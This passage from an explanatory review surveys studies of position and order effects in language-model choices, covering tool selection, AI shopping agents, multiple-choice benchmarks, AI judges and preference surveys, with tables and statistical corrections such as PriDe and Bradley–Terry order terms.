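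The test with the optional field shows the clearest limit to the position effect. Both email tools accepted a recipient, a subject and a message, but only one also accepted a copy address. When the request didn't mention copying anyone, models picked the first-listed tool in 81–100% of trials. But when the request asked for a copy to a second person, all five models picked the tool that could send one in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. The models must therefore have processed the second tool's parameters, so their usual preference for the first tool wasn't due to overlooking them.

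The exception came when the researchers changed the capable tool's "to" field to the misleading name "recipient_id" and repeated the requests for a copy. Gemini and Qwen still chose the capable tool every time. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose it in only 53–67% of trials and otherwise called a tool that couldn't do what the user had asked. When the field names were clear, position alone never caused this kind of error.

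An AI agent's preference for the first of two equivalent tools may do little harm to users. It mainly affects developers, because the order in which an application lists the tools can determine which one the agent uses.

### Two products in two browser tabs

Shopping agents often read products one after another instead of seeing them side by side. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* using ABxLab, software that intercepts web pages and edits them before the agent reads them. The agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to put the better product in the cart. It read the pages as text and wrote down its thoughts before each action.

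The researchers tested 17 models on 50 pairs of similar products. A sales message, such as a claim that the product was a best seller, appeared on the first product, on the second or on neither. With ten different messages, this made 1,500 trials per model. The original pairs had similar prices and ratings. The researchers then repeated the experiment with pairs that had identical ratings, and again after editing those pairs to make their prices identical too.

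Cherep and colleagues report order effects as the chance of choosing a product viewed first minus the chance of choosing one viewed second, in percentage points. An effect of −50 means the agent chose the first product about 25% of the time and the second about 75%. The table gives the effects for some of the models.

| Chooser | Original pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
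| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 92.0 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.7 | −6.2 | −13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.1 | −16.2 | −27.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −0.3 | −18.6 | −43.9 |
| o3 | 13.4 | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | −53.6 | −42.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −13.6 | −22.1 | −50.5 |
| People | 4.0 | – | – |

GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first item and hardly responded to ratings, prices or sales messages in any version of the experiment. By contrast, most models favoured the product they viewed second. When ratings matched, 13 of the 17 models had a statistically significant order effect, and 12 of those favoured the second product. The count was the same when prices matched too.

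With the original pairs, order had a significant effect on only four models. One reason is that 14 of the 17 models clearly favoured the higher-rated product, o4 Mini by 81 points, which left fewer choices that order could change. The other is that the 1,500 trials cover only 50 pairs, so an effect has to be large to be distinguishable from differences between the products themselves. Even GPT-4o Mini's 21-point lean towards the second product was not significant.

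Within the GPT-5 family, smaller models seem to be more affected by position. With ratings and prices matched, the bias towards the second product was 5 points in GPT-5, 27 in GPT-5 Mini and 44 in GPT-5 Nano. But Google's large Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 47 points, was almost as affected as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### How people compare

Cherep and colleagues showed the original pairs to 30 people, who made 50 choices each. They favoured the first product by 4 points, which could be chance. The researchers conclude that agents are much more susceptible than people to all the influences they tested. Ratings, for example, had an effect of 5 points in people and more than 60 points in seven of the models.

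The data support the claim that some models have far larger order effects than people do on average, but they don't show that a typical model differs much from a typical person when products have different ratings. People saw only the original pairs, where the median size of the effect among the 17 models was 10 points, regardless of direction. The median rose to 19 points with matched ratings and 27 with matched prices as well, but people might also have relied more on order when the products differed less. A group average near zero can also hide strong order effects in individuals that go in opposite directions.

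### One model, three displays

Both shopping studies tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so each model can be compared across displays.

| Model | Best place on the page of eight | Best place in the text list of eight | Favoured tab, with rating and price matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | First | Second |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | First | Second |
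| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | Third | Second |

GPT-4.1 and Claude both favour the first product in a list but the second product in a pair of tabs. The direction of the bias depends on the display as well as the model, so a correction estimated on one display could make the bias worse on another.

Two features of the tab experiment could explain the difference. When the agent decides, the product it viewed last is the most recent text in its context, and position encodings tend to favour nearby text. The agent is also probably still on that product's page, so choosing it takes one click, while choosing the other means going back to the first tab. The order effect alone isn't enough to tell which is responsible. If the extra click is the cause, the bias comes from how the agent navigates and is weak evidence of how it compares products.

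In both the shopping and tool experiments, content could outweigh position. When Claude had information that the user was price sensitive, a lower price affected its choice more than position did, and models chose a tool that could meet the request wherever it was listed. Between close substitutes, however, order often determined the choice, and the favored position depended on the model. All five recent models in the tool study leaned towards the first of two nearly identical tools, but the shopping agents differed in which column they favored, and GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 leaned in opposite directions on the same matched pairs.

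### Reasoning effort

Allouah and colleagues left out models with built-in reasoning, partly because shoppers would have to wait longer for an answer. Their prompt did ask for an explanation before the purchase. Li and colleagues switched reasoning off, or set it to the minimum for Gemini. Both studies therefore tested agents in a fast, low-cost configuration.

More reasoning appears to weaken position effects. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026, revised October 2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort. Position affected the final choice mainly at the lower levels. Some models penalised products in the middle of the list, and more reasoning reduced the penalty in each of them. How much position affects an agent's choices may therefore depend on a setting that its operator chose to save time or money.

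The tab experiment's results are consistent with this for OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and GPT-5, which had order effects of 5 points or less when ratings and prices matched. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, but it chose the product it viewed second about 74% of the time.

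## Position effects in multiple-choice tests, AI judging and preference surveys

In multiple-choice tests, AI judging and surveys of models' own preferences, researchers use each pick as a measurement, so a position effect causes an error in a score, a ranking or a list of values. The error is easy to see in tests because they have an answer key. Researchers can sometimes compare an AI judge's verdicts with human votes, but they have no such check for preference surveys.

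### Moving the right answer

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every correct answer in MMLU, a widely used exam with four options per question, to the same letter. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models they tested.

| Model | Original order | All correct answers at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
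| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon Instruct 40B | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Llama 30B scored 14 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo in the original order but 3 points above it when every correct answer was at A. Averaged over all four positions of the correct answer, Llama 30B scored 53.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.2%, almost exactly their original scores. The bias therefore barely shows in the total score when an exam spreads its correct answers evenly, even though many individual answers depend on it.

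Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reported much larger effects but used a different measure. For each question, they looked for the order of options that most helped the model and the one that most hurt it. GPT-4 scored 57% on abstract algebra in the original order, 80% with the most helpful orders and 27% with the most harmful ones. The gap between the best and worst scores ranged from 13 points for GPT-4 on logic puzzles to 74 points for the older InstructGPT on the same puzzles.

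These gaps are extremes that no ordinary exam would reach, and they reflect the model's uncertainty as well as position effects. A model that guessed at random in each of the 24 possible orders of four options would get nearly every question right at least once and wrong at least once, so its gap would approach 100 points without any position effect. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute the sensitivity to questions where the model is uncertain between its top two or three candidates. The bias was usually strongest when the top two candidates were first and last, and weakest when they were next to each other.

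Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the letters or the positions of the options caused the bias. They measured bias as the standard deviation of a model's success rate across the different letters of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be "C", but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its answer. Most of that model's bias therefore came from the letters. In other models, including Llama 30B, much of the bias remained without letters. Removing the letters also usually lowered accuracy, so it is not a practical remedy.

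### Dividing out the prior

Zheng and colleagues' own remedy, called PriDe, corrects the probabilities that a model gives to the letters. It assumes that each of these probabilities is the product of two parts:

*P*(letter) = prior(letter) × belief(option at that letter) / *Z*

The prior is the model's leaning towards a letter whatever option stands there. The belief is the probability it would give the option's content without that leaning, and *Z* is the number that makes the results add up to 1. The correction then takes five steps:

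1. Draw a small random sample of the questions, such as 5%.
2. Put each sampled question to the model in every rotation of the options, and record the probability of each letter.
3. For each letter, average the logarithms of its probabilities over the rotations. Every option stands at every letter once, so content adds the same amount to each letter's average. Converting the averages back and rescaling them to add up to 1 leaves the prior.
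4. Average the priors over the sampled questions.
5. Ask each remaining question once, divide the probability of each letter by its prior, and rescale.

The table shows an invented question with three options, X, Y and Z.

| Order of the options | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 50.0% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Y, Z, X | 66.7% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Z, X, Y | 28.6% | 28.6% | 42.9% |

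Averaging the logarithms in each column and converting back gives 45.7%, 22.8% and 22.8%, which rescale to a prior of 50% for A and 25% each for B and C. Dividing the first row by this prior gives 1, 1.5 and 0.5, which rescale to 33%, 50% and 17%. The correction therefore changes the model's answer from X to Y.

In log-odds, the division becomes a subtraction. In the first row, X leads Y by ln(50/37.5), or 0.29. Being at A instead of B adds ln(50/25), or 0.69. Subtracting the second from the first leaves −0.41, which corresponds to the corrected ratio of 33 to 50. PriDe is therefore the conditional logit with a content term for each option and a fixed term for each letter. The letter term combines the effects of label and position, because A always comes first.

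With four options, rotating every question takes four calls per question. PriDe with a 5% sample averages 1.15, since 5% of the questions need four calls and the rest need one. When calls were limited, PriDe reduced the bias more than using the same number of calls to rotate as many questions as possible. The estimated prior hardly changed between samples of 2% and 20%. A prior estimated on one subject also worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different.

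The method needs few calls only when the model's probabilities are available. They were not available for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the team estimated them from 100 sampled answers to each prompt, which raises the total to about 115 calls per question. A letter that never appears in those answers has an estimated probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is not finite, so the separation problem arises again. A single prior also cannot correct a bias that varies from question to question.

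### Newer models on questions with right answers

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (*Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*) gave five models, including Gemini 2 and Gemma 3 12B, thousands of two-option questions in Italian, with the options in both orders. Position had almost no effect when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer, but the effect grew when they removed the passage. They describe the bias as growing exponentially with uncertainty, but their levels of uncertainty are categories with no numerical scale, so the results show only that the bias increases.

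*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) includes results for 2026 models. One of its tests was JudgeBench, where a model must pick the correct one of two answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Half of the 16 models tested in both orders changed their answer on at least 17% of the items. The rate was 38% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for Llama 3.3 70B and 23% for GLM-5. A model that switches is right in only one of the two orders, so a rate of 38% would by itself lower accuracy by about 19 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which picked the correct answer about 96% of the time, switched less often on JudgeBench than on an easier test of chatbot answers.

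Newer models can therefore still be sensitive to order on questions with right answers, although order can change only a few of the best models' answers. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so their figures may not apply to normal use of those models.

Some AI judges grade an answer by picking a score from a list of descriptions, which makes grading a multiple-choice question too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that these judges favour scores at particular places in the list. For most models, averaging over a few random orders of the descriptions was enough to reduce this error, but averaging improved agreement with human graders mainly for the models with a strong bias.

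### Judging each pair twice

Most AI judges compare two answers. The standard check for position bias is a *swap test*, which shows the judge the pair once in each order. A common rule is to accept the verdict if the same answer wins both times and record a tie otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this rule and says it eliminates systematic position bias at double the cost.

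That is true only of the bias's direction. The red stapler won 90% of the time in first place and 40% in second. If the two verdicts are independent, it wins both comparisons 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4) and loses both 6% of the time (0.1 × 0.6). The verdicts disagree the other 58% of the time, and the red stapler's score depends on how the researcher treats those disagreements.

| Treatment of disagreements | Red's score |
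|---|---|
| Tie, worth half a win to each side | 65% |
| Dropped from the data | 86% |
| Kept, with a position term in the model | 71% |

Counting a disagreement between the two orders as half a win always gives the same expected score as averaging the orders, so it biases the score towards one half by the same amount. Dropping the disagreements removes the position effect, because the advantage of first place in one order cancels the disadvantage of second place in the other. But red then has to win in both orders, which doubles its log-odds from 0.90 to 1.79. Halving them gives the correct 71%. This works if the judge's verdicts are random. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, each pair is either always kept or always dropped, and only the pairs that are easy for it to judge remain.

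The tie rule also discards the direction of each disagreement. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted these directions for three judges that compared summaries of news articles.

| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | Chose the first summary both times | Chose the second both times | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

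Haiku chose whichever summary came second in 87% of its 908 pairs, yet the tie rule would treat all of them as cases where the two summaries were about equally good. DeepSeek's disagreements are fewer and more mixed, so in many of them the summaries could really be about equally good.

### The Bradley–Terry model with an order term

Sports statisticians had the same problem with home advantage. In the Bradley–Terry model, each team has a strength *π*, and team *i* beats team *j* with probability *π*ᵢ/(*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ). *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives Davidson and Beaver's version, which includes an advantage *γ* for the team at home or, in other comparisons, the option that comes first:

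*P*(*i* beats *j* when *i* is first) = *γπ*ᵢ / (*γπ*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ)

If two answers have strengths 3 and 1, and coming first multiplies an answer's strength by *γ* = 2, the stronger answer wins 6/7 (86%) of comparisons when it comes first and 3/5 (60%) when it comes second. Without an order effect, it would win 75%. Its log-odds of winning are ln 3 + ln 2 when it comes first and ln 3 − ln 2 when it comes second, so ln *γ* is the position term. For a panel of AI judges, researchers estimate a separate *γ* for each judge.

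If the judge may declare a tie, the statistical model needs another parameter for how readily the judge does so. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes software that estimates this parameter and the order term together. Unlike the tie rule, this model can distinguish a judge that calls two answers equal from one that always picks the second.

An order term can also reduce the number of calls to the judge. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) presents it as an alternative to asking about every pair twice, once in each order. The two orders don't need to be equally common. Cai and colleagues tested this with five order-sensitive judges on three collections of human votes. Their estimates stayed stable when only 5% of the comparisons were in the reverse order, whereas a fit that ignored order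 became much worse. A researcher who plans for the order term from the start therefore needs almost no extra calls.

Accounting for position can also change a ranking. Liu and colleagues reanalysed AI verdicts on six older chatbots from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with human verdicts. Adding position terms to their statistical model moved GPT-4 into first place, ahead of Anthropic's first Claude model. The whole ranking then matched one that the team fitted to 1,689 human votes. The position terms only slightly improved predictions of individual human votes.

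The same correction can recover useful information from a judge that looks useless. On another of the team's datasets, Mixtral 8x7B appeared almost insensitive to quality and ranked 19th of 20 judges. After the correction, it ranked 15th, and its estimated sensitivity was about 40 times as high. But the correction can't recover information that the verdicts don't contain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of comparisons in a third dataset, and in the team's test its estimated sensitivity was still zero after the correction.

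An order term does not correct for other biases, such as a judge's preference for long answers or for answers by models from its own family. Researchers can add terms for these biases, but the data may not be able to separate them from quality. For example, Liu and colleagues prove that when all judges and candidates come from two families, and each judge prefers its own family's answers, different combinations of quality and favouritism fit the data equally well. Adding a judge from a third family helps. A judge without any position effect can still disagree with people, so Cai and colleagues follow their correction with a second one based on human votes.

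### How biased current judges are

In the broadest recent measurements, made in March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues had 21 models judge 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench answers in both orders. They report how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%, but not in which direction.

| Judge | Distance from 50%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
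| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

Newer or larger models are not always less biased. GPT-5.4 was more biased than GPT-4o mini, which is almost two years older and much cheaper. The team had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all stay below 5 points because they are reasoning models, but only Gemini did. However, the reasoning was switched off, so this is a weak test of the prediction.

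A model can give consistent verdicts and still have a strong position bias. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for giving the same verdict on repeated comparisons, yet it had the largest position bias of the models tested.

A judge can choose the first answer about 50% of the time overall and still have opposite biases on different questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study with 29 questions, GPT-4.1 mini favoured the first answer on 17, which could be chance. But on 24 of the 29, its verdicts depended on order more than chance would explain. A report on a judge should therefore include how often its verdict changes when the answers are swapped, as well as its average bias. On MT-Bench, the median rate of such changes among Norman and colleagues' judges was 9%.

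Other studies differ even on which position judges favour. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), three judges picked the first answer 61–66% of the time. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that eight models overall picked the second answer about 61% of the time. GPT-4o mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* but overwhelmingly favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a modest bias on chatbot answers and an extreme one on summaries. A published figure for a judge is therefore no substitute for measuring its bias on the researcher's own prompt and material.

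These biases can change leaderboard rankings. Many leaderboards use Elo ratings, a version of the Bradley–Terry model. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* reports that some leading models' ratings shift by more than 100 points when they are fitted to comparisons that show the answers in only one order. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of comparisons, so a shift that large can reverse the ranking of two closely matched models. Averaging over both orders reduced the problem but did not remove it.

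Telling the judge to ignore order takes less computation than judging both orders, but it is unreliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests telling the judge that the order is random. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a similar instruction on MMLU, its bias rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points. In one of Padolsey's tests, a request to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second answer by more than 5 points. Developers can also train a judge to be consistent. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes rewarding the judge for giving the correct verdict in both orders. This requires extra computation during training instead of at each comparison, but users still need a swap test to find out whether it worked.

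### Turning forced choices into utilities

Surveys of models' own preferences use the same kind of comparison, but the options are states of the world instead of answers. For *Utility Engineering*, the researchers wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed models two outcomes at a time, asked which they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. In most experiments they gave the model each prompt ten times and then repeated it with the outcomes swapped.

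The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so asking about all of them in both orders would take about 2.5 million calls per model. The team instead chose pairs step by step, concentrating on those likely to be most informative. It then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which resembles the conditional logit but uses normally distributed noise. Each outcome has a mean utility *μ* and its own variance *σ*²:

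*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Φ converts its argument into a probability, with Φ(0) equal to one half. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks *x* 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, the share falls to 69%.

The formula has no position term because the researchers average over both orders before fitting it. When position pulls a percentage towards one half, the fit must move the two means closer together or increase the variances. The estimated utilities therefore reflect both how much the model values an outcome and how easily order sways its choice.

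Utilities of this kind predict new choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted them to choices that seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, made about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices overall, and at least 89% for every combination of model and topic. This is strong evidence that the choices follow an order. It is weaker evidence about close pairs, because a fit can reach such figures by getting the many easy pairs right. The paper also reports that these preferences did not work as incentives when the researchers tried to motivate the models with them.

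### Indifference or no preference

When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. *Utility Engineering* interprets such answers as a learned way of expressing indifference. A person with no preference may also always choose "A" when a questionnaire requires an answer. The paper also reports that the bias favors the same position across a model's uncertain choices, is less common in larger models, and disappears when one option is clearly better.

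All of this is also consistent with a position effect that outweighs a weak preference, as are the better predictions from averaging over both orders. The paper reports that GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes stayed nearly the same with other labels, such as "Red" and "Blue". But if those rankings also combine answers from both orders, their stability can't show what produced the "A" answers.

The model may also have no ranking of the two outcomes at all. Philosophers distinguish this from indifference by improving one option slightly. Someone who values $3,000 and a car exactly equally should take $3,100 over the car, while someone who can't compare them may still have no preference. GPT-4o's answers switched somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, but the three sums used are too far apart for this test.

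Varying the sums in smaller steps would help. If GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders over a range of several thousand dollars, its answers don't reflect exact indifference throughout that range. Within the range, the probability of "A" should rise steadily with the sum at A if position is overriding a weak preference, and stay flat if the model has no ranking. For open-weight models, researchers can read these probabilities from one call in each order. For closed models, they need repeated sampling at every step, and if the model answers "A" every time, the samples can't distinguish the two explanations.

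Another approach is to let the model decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could also answer "Equal Preference", which roughly means indifference, or "Depends", which roughly means no fixed ranking. They gave one of these answers to between 48% and 100% of direct questions about their preferences. Qwen 3 8B mostly chose "Depends", while Gemma 3 4B chose "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases. This approach needs no extra calls, but it doesn't reveal the true answer, because developers may have trained a model to avoid taking sides. The neutral reply also has its own position and label, which could affect how often the model picks it.

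An even split can also come from firm preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that one model's repeated choices mix several different rankings. If a model ranks the money first in half its answers and the car first in the other half, its choices split 50–50 although the model is never indifferent. Such a model would pick each outcome about equally often whichever was listed first, so recording the order can distinguish it from a model that always answers "A". Pooling the orders before the fit removes that difference.

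The choice of format matters most when the results sound alarming. One of the best-known findings of *Utility Engineering* is that models value human lives differently depending on the country. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) again found a hierarchy when it asked about lives in different countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but the scores were much more uniform on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. The models may have a slight preference that only a forced choice brings out, or the forced choice may create most of the hierarchy. Showing the countries in both orders rules out a consistent advantage for whichever comes first, but it can't show which explanation is right.

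## When the position effect depends on the options

The additive formula gives each place in the list a fixed amount of log-odds, whichever option is there. For the red stapler, being listed first added 1.30, and removing that amount left a 71% preference for red. But the same picks could come from a model that sometimes takes the first item regardless of content and otherwise chooses on content alone. This *first-item model* implies a different preference for red, so researchers need to know which of the two is more accurate.

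### One pair of rates, two answers

Let *λ* be the probability that the model takes the first item regardless, and *q* the probability that it picks red when it chooses on content. When red stands first, it wins all the blind picks and a share *q* of the others. When it stands second, it wins only the share *q* of the others:

*P*(red when first) = *λ* + (1 − *λ*)*q*

*P*(red when second) = (1 − *λ*)*q*

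The model picked red 90% of the time when it was listed first and 40% when it was listed second. The difference is *λ*, so the model blindly picks the first option half the time. Red's 40% in second place must come from the other half, so *q* = 0.40/0.50, or 80%.

The additive and first-item models each have two unknowns, so both fit the two rates perfectly. Repeating the same pair a thousand times would measure the rates more precisely but would not show whether the preference for red is 71% or 80%. Testing pairs with other differences in quality can show which it is. In the table, red gets progressively better while the effect of first place stays at 1.30 in the additive model and *λ* stays at 0.50 in the first-item model.

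| Red's share on content alone | Additive: red first | Additive: red second | First-item: red first | First-item: red second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 21% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 97% | 71% | 95% | 45% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 96% | 99.5% | 49.5% |

The two models make similar predictions when the staplers are equally good, but very different ones when red is much better. In the additive model, second place divides red's odds by about 3.7, so odds of 99 to 1 fall only to about 27 to 1. In the first-item model, no option can win more than 1 − *λ* of the time from second place, however good it is. Twenty calls with a far better red stapler in second place should be enough to distinguish the models, since red would win about 19 under the additive model and about 10 under the first-item model.

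The tool experiment by Li and colleagues came close to this test. When two email tools were equally suitable, models picked the first at least 81% of the time. Blind picks could explain this only if *λ* were at least 0.62, in which case a tool listed second could be picked at most 38% of the time. But when only one tool could meet the request, all five models picked it every time, whether it was listed first or second.

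### How often position decides between two portfolios

Buchanan and Foster ran a similar test with three kinds of portfolio pairs. In dominance pairs, one portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk. In trade-off pairs, the higher return came with a higher risk. In near-equal pairs, the two had the same utility under the formula fitted to that model. Each pair appeared in both orders. If the model's more likely answer was the same label both times, position or the letter that went with it had decided the choice.

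| Kind of pair | Position decided, average | Lowest and highest model | Average content difference, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 0% | 0% and 0% | 6.1 |
| Trade-off | 14% | 4% and 20% | 4.2 |
| Near-equal | 42% | 27% and 59% | 1.8 |

These rates cover only the study's seven open-weight models, from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Llama families, and not its GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The 14% and 42% are averages, and some models were well above them. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rate on near-equal pairs, and Qwen 3 8B had the highest on trade-offs.

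The additive model predicts this pattern, because position can determine a choice only when its effect is larger than the content difference. The zero also rules out a first-item model with *λ* above one half, which would pick the first portfolio in every pair. A smaller *λ* remains possible, because the dominant portfolio would then be the more likely answer in both orders.

Buchanan and Foster write in their main text that models show a position bias only between identical portfolios, so the bias has no economic consequence. Their trade-off result contradicts this, because for one pair in seven the order determined which portfolio the model favoured, even though the two differed in return and risk.

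### The position term is not constant

The additive model also predicts that the position term is the same for every pair. Buchanan and Foster checked this by estimating the term twice, first on pairs selected to make the estimates precise and then on random pairs. Their results for identical portfolios provide a third measurement. They report these results as an index from 1 (no position effect) to 0 (a total effect), which the last column of the table converts to log-odds. The conversion gives only a minimum for the average size of the effect, without its direction.

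| Model | Selected pairs | Random pairs | Identical portfolios (minimum size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.38 | 1.60 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | −0.99 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.57 | −0.72 | 10 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.36 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 1.9 |

A positive number means the model leans towards the first portfolio, labeled "A". Qwen 3 8B leans towards "A" on the selected pairs and towards "B" on the random ones, so a researcher who used only one set would get the direction wrong for the other. Ten separate random draws all gave values between −1.06 and −0.92, so the lean towards "B" wasn't due to one unusual sample.

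Most of the models showed a much larger position effect when the two portfolios were identical. Qwen 3 14B's position term was about 1.5 on ordinary pairs and at least 7.7 on identical ones. An effect of 7.7 on ordinary pairs would have outweighed most content differences. Perhaps these models detect that the two options are the same and then follow a tie-breaking rule, which a fixed position term can't represent.

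Within the random pairs, the position term also varied with how hard the choice was. Buchanan and Foster sorted the pairs into three groups by difficulty and compared the average position term in each. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap between the highest and lowest group averages was 0.07, which is small compared with the model's overall average of 0.56. For Gemma 4 31B, the gap was 0.85, which is larger than that model's overall average. A fixed position term is therefore a good approximation on ordinary pairs for some models but not for others.

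### What first place is worth in money

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures influences on AI shoppers in terms of price. The researchers showed models two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and asked which one they would recommend. One description ended with an extra sentence, such as one calling the product a best-seller. The researchers then raised that product's price in steps of up to 26% and found the premium at which the model chose it half the time. They call this premium the sentence's *price-equivalent*.

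Each product had the sentence equally often and was listed first equally often. Testing one sentence took 1,152 trials, with 24 calls for each of six product pairs at eight prices. Varying the price this way avoids separation. The main audit covered seven models and 113,472 trials, most of them in July 2026.

The same method can express the advantage of first place as a price difference. The researchers removed the extra sentences, made the two products identical and raised the price of one. At equal prices, every model chose the first product nearly every time. The table shows the premium at which the first product's share fell to one half, and how often models chose the more expensive product at three premiums. A model that always chooses the first product would score 50% in each of the last three columns, because the more expensive product came first in half the trials.

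| Model | Price of first place | Dearer chosen at +2% | At +10% | At +80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% | 24% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 47% | 35% | 21% |
| Nova Micro | Over 80% | 38% | 44% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Over 80% | 50% | 50% | 42% |

GPT-4o nearly always took the first of two identical products, but when their prices differed by 2%, it chose the cheaper one in 98% of trials. This is strong evidence that it processed both prices rather than picking blindly. Small differences also had a large effect on choices among otherwise identical listings in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop. The 1.0% figure is approximate. The choice had already reversed at a premium of 2%, so the true value could be anywhere between 0% and 2%.

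The last three models seem to fit the first-item model better, because they often chose the first product even when it cost 80% more. But when prices were equal, Nova Micro and GPT-4o mini always chose a product described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers, even when it was listed second. They did take the second description into account, so they must be insensitive to price. Of the seven models, only Llama 3.1 8B comes close to ignoring what the options are. It chose the best-seller in only 55% of trials and the first product about 97% of the time overall.

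Presentation can change this too. In a separate test that showed both products in a single image, the model took the first one in every trial when prices were equal. It took the first one 79% of the time when one product cost 15% more, and 78% of the time when the difference was 30%. A model choosing purely on price would take the first product half the time. Either a first-item model with *λ* of about 0.6 or a model that stops responding to further price increases would produce this plateau.

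### A sentence can be worth more in first place

Buecheler and colleagues also calculated price-equivalents separately for each order. The table gives GPT-4o's results for headphones.

| Extra sentence | Product listed first | Product listed second | Both orders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 16.2% | 10.1% | 12.9% |
| #1 best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 22.8% | 20.4% | 21.4% |
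| Recommended by audio experts | 25.7% | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Only a few left in stock | 6.1% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Has a printed serial number | 7.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

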